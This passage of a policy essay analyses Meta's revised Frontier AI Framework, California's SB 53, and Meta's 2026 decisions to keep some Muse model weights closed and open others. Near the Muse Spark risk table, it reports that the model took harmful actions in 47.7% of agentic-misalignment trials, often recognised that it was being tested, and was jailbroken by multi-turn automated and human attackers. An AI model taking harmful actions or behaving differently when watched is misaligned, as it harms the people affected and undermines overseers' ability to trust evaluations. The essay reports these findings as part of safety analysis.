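| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. |
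| Moderate (version 2: "moderate or lower") | Release | Deploy | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario. |

In version 2, Meta may deploy a high-risk or critical-risk model only after mitigations have reduced its risk to moderate. Meta may keep developing a critical-risk model only if "catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels".

One reason to call version 2 weaker is that Meta changed the default from stopping unless it finds a solution to proceeding once it has one. Meta writes in its change log that all the thresholds "now permit proceeding" with sufficient mitigations. In the Framework's original introduction, Meta said that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". Version 2 has almost the same sentence without the words about stopping. Meta also removed the instructions to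 pause and investigate, and the rule that only a small number of experts could have access to a critical model. It replaced them with "protocols for heightened access controls" that two executives oversee. The table also does not define "acceptable levels".

The counterargument is that the old rules were conditional too, since they let Meta proceed at both levels once mitigation had worked. Elsewhere in version 2, Meta states the condition on development more firmly than in the table, saying it will continue only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. It adds that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which in practice means a pause, whatever term is used in the table.

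Version 2 is also stricter in some respects. Meta can now rate a model critical because of risks during development, including theft of the weights, misuse inside the company or the model acting on its own. The new table lacks the provision that let Meta lower a model from critical to high by adding a threat scenario. The new rules also apply to closed products, which settles most of the doubt about whether "do not release" covered Meta's own apps.

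Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the high-risk rule in use. When Meta tested the model without safeguards, it could not rule out that the model reached the high threshold for both cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It then added several layers of mitigation, judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and released the model in July. The old rules would probably have allowed the same release. Much of the difference is in the label, because Meta now assigns the rating before mitigation, so it can call a model high risk and still release it.

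Version 2 covers more dangers and should catch more models, but it is less clear about what Meta must do about the worst of them. This is a loss because anyone could have checked whether Meta had stopped, whereas only Meta can say whether a risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues had asked companies to justify their revisions so that readers could tell sensible adaptation from retreat. In version 2, Meta promises to record a justification for each change in the change log, but the April 2026 entry lists the changes without explaining why Meta dropped the requirement to "stop".

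Meta still used the version 2 title in July 2026, but by October it had renamed the policy the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the name used in its announcement of Muse Spark Open. Meta wrote that the model met the thresholds for release but did not describe those thresholds or mention any revision, so the announcement leaves unclear whether the rules changed along with the name.

### What California's law adds

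When the Framework appeared, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text quoted by METR. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, it must also cover models that a company uses only internally. That requirement may be why Meta added internal-use risk reports in version 2.

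A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Meta, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would embarrass it and might hurt it more than the fine. The law also requires the company to have a framework and publish it, which makes it harder to abandon one quietly.

Meta still writes the rules it has to follow. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and the wording of version 2 makes this uncertainty more important. If Meta had promised to stop and kept training, a regulator would have had a fairly simple case. Under version 2, the regulator would have to prove that Meta continued development when risks were not "within acceptable levels". It would first have to establish what level was acceptable, and version 2 leaves most of that judgement to Meta.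 Companies that can be punished for breaking their commitments also have a reason to make them vaguer. There is no evidence that Meta changed its wording for this reason, but the change does reduce its legal exposure.

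## Whether Meta retreated from open release

In February 2025, news reports treated the Framework as a change in Meta's position. TechCrunch's *Meta says it may stop development of AI systems it deems too risky* (2025) contrasted it with Zuckerberg's pledge to make artificial general intelligence openly available one day. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* said Meta seemed to be growing more cautious. The Center for AI Policy similarly called the document a "refreshing concession" but added that Meta had not acted entirely by choice, because it had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

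That promise weakens the case that Meta retreated in February 2025. Meta had accepted the principle nine months earlier, and Zuckerberg had told Patel even earlier that he might keep a model closed. In the Framework, Meta also said it intended to keep releasing models openly, and at first it did. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 and those of Code World Model later that year. But the release of Code World Model is weak evidence about Meta's willingness to hold back, because Meta had rated its risk moderate and the Framework allowed its release. Testing that willingness properly required a model that Meta considered more dangerous, and the first publicly known one arrived in April 2026.

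### The letter of July 2025

By then Zuckerberg had become more guarded in public about open release. On 30 July 2025 he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about building AI that surpasses human abilities and giving everyone their own. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

The letter gave safety as the only reason to be careful about what to open-source. On Meta's earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg said that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta had never open-sourced everything. But he also said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. A year earlier, he had argued that publishing its models would not hurt Meta's revenue because it did not sell access to them.

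### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026. People could use it in the Meta AI assistant but could not download the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy.

Meta didn't present the change as permanent. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Axios reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark under an open-source licence (extract in Slashdot, *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*).

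Wang later gave a safety reason for the closed release. "It actually triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training," he told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Telecomlive. He singled out biological risk but said several other risks were elevated too. According to Telecomlive, Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release.

Commentators paid more attention to Meta's business. *Life After Llama*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, said Meta was investing in the abilities that mattered most for its products. It also recalled that Meta had been accused of training Llama 4 on benchmark answers, and had then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI and reorganised its labs. This background makes a commercial motive plausible, since Meta had spent heavily to catch up and had less reason to give the result to its rivals, but it is only circumstantial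 evidence about the decision on the weights.

Wang's explanation has better documentary support. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. It rated cyberattacks and loss of control "moderate or lower". The table gives some of the main results, in per cent, beside those of three closed rivals. A dash means Meta gave no figure.

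| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT: practical virology | 49.7 | 49.5 | – | 46.9 |
| BioTIER: refusal of dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 75.4 | 95.4 | 59.2 |
| CyBench: hacking challenges solved at the first attempt | 65.4 | – | 93.0 | – |
| CyberGym: further cybersecurity tasks | 43.5 | – | 66.6 | – |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | 89.1 | 90.3 | 83.4 | 44.1 |
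| Agentic Misalignment: harmful actions (lower is better) | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark matched its strongest rivals on virology knowledge, and Meta found that it substantially outperformed human experts on biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested it on the practical obstacles to acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. It scored 66.7% on the chemical tasks, 50% on the biological ones and 92% on carrying out an attack.

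The best of three open-weight models that Meta tested for comparison scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92% on the same tasks. Under the original Framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what people could already download, as it had argued for Code World Model. Under version 2, it rated Muse Spark high risk anyway. The stricter wording, "substantially contribute", seems to have affected that rating.

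Muse Spark was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, and it completed none of the ten scenarios in a harder test of realistic attacks. In loss-of-control tests, it took harmful actions in 47.7% of the Agentic Misalignment trials, just inside the 50% that Meta gives in version 2 as an example of acceptable behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities.

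Opening Muse Spark's weights would have been difficult because its biological safeguards depended partly on Meta controlling access to the model. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' activity over time. Only the trained refusals would remain in a released copy, and retraining can remove them. Meta did not test such retraining because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a future deployment required one. The "moderate or lower" rating therefore applied to Muse Spark inside Meta AI and could not justify an open release.

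Meta could also fix weaknesses in the model because it ran the model on its own servers. In one test, an automated attacker that adapted its messages over several turns got Muse Spark to break content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside human testers also found a few working jailbreaks, and Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch.

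### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

Over the next six months Meta released both open and closed models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Open, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open, under Meta's own licence with commercial terms |

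In June, Meta also released a version called Muse Spark Contemplating inside Meta AI, after again finding high chemical and biological risk before safeguards, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). With version 1.1 in July, Meta could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk.

Muse Glimmer was a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower", so the policy allowed Meta to publish the model.

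Zuckerberg promoted open models in an essay that August, as part of a publicity campaign about competition with Chinese developers, repeating the national-interest argument Meta had made in 2024. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggested that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. Glimmer suited all these purposes, and Meta gave up little by releasing it, because the company could win back developers with a small model while keeping the large one to itself.

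When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would also release the weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) connected the question to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Kitson (2026) also thought that Meta's strategy fitted the exemption, in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, whatever their licence, so it could be a reason to release the weights of a small model like Glimmer but is a weak reason to release those of a model near the frontier.

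Zuckerberg made his view clearer that month in an interview on the Sources podcast. He said he was "much more worried" about a few labs or people controlling very capable AI, and he called it "quite dangerous" that some labs trained more advanced models without releasing them. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* noted that he wanted wide access to AI but did not want all of it to be open. He had argued for publishing weights in 2024, but now a closed model could serve his purpose if enough people could use it. His criticism is also in some tension with Meta's own promise to withhold dangerous models.

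Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on 12 October, fits this newer idea of openness. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the model and a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable models. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid services but cannot download it. Kitson reports that Wang told Bloomberg Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He was describing a general practice, and "performance" could refer to a technical problem or to Meta's lead over competitors.

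Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Without it and another new American model, he wrote, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

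Meta said it released the model because everyone should have access to the best models and because open weights help safety research. Wang also gave a strategic reason, which was that he expected open source to dominate AI and wanted the centre of that work to stay in the United States. He welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using the model.

### What changed between April and October

Meta kept Muse Spark closed because of biological risk, but six months afterwards it published the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open. Meta wrote that this version had received additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release." The announcement doesn't give the model's risk level before or after the safeguards. If the renamed policy kept the release rule in version 2, Meta must have judged the remaining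 risk to be moderate or lower.

Users can retrain this model. Meta encourages them to customise it, and PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning it on the day of the release. Extra safety training therefore adequately addresses the risk only if it survives attempts to remove it, or if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge in the first place. Version 2 requires Meta to test this before an open release, but the model's release announcement doesn't describe such a test.

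The stronger Chinese models that people could already download may also have reassured Meta. Meta did not make that argument in the announcement, and under version 2 the comparison with those models should matter less than it once did.

Meta's decisions about which weights to publish only partly follow the models' risk ratings, which suggests that safety was not the only factor. Glimmer had a low rating and was open, while the first Muse Spark had a high rating before safeguards and was closed. But Muse Spark 1.1 raised more concerns before safeguards than the original had, and Meta still opened the version that came after it. The decisions more closely match each model's place in Meta's range. Meta published a small model and then an older version of a large one, but not Muse Wonder, its best.

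This pattern does not prove that the safety reason was a pretext. Meta's most capable model is likely to be both the most dangerous and the most commercially valuable, so either motive would lead the company to keep it closed. Delaying a release for some months also gives staff time to improve the model's safeguards. The evidence for a safety motive is strongest for the first Muse Spark, where a published assessment supports Wang's account. Wang's general remark about security and performance is much weaker evidence for Muse Wonder.

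Meta partly retreated from open release in 2026. It had published its largest Llama model in 2024, but by October 2026 it was selling access to its best model and publishing the weights of weaker ones. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that the choice would become harder if the model itself became the product, as it did with Muse Wonder.

### Whether Meta has withheld a model under the policy

The first Muse Spark is the closest Meta is known to have come to withholding a model because of its danger. Meta found high biological risk and kept the weights private, and its chief AI officer linked the two. But Meta made the model available to the public through its assistant. In its published assessment, Meta explained why it allowed that use and did not record a decision to refuse an open release.

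As of late October 2026, Meta was not publicly known to have withheld a model from the public entirely, or stopped developing one, because of the policy. Its best-known unreleased model is Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Meta had delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, which is a problem of quality rather than danger. Meta could have shelved a dangerous model without disclosing it, since version 2 requires a public preparedness report only for models that Meta releases.
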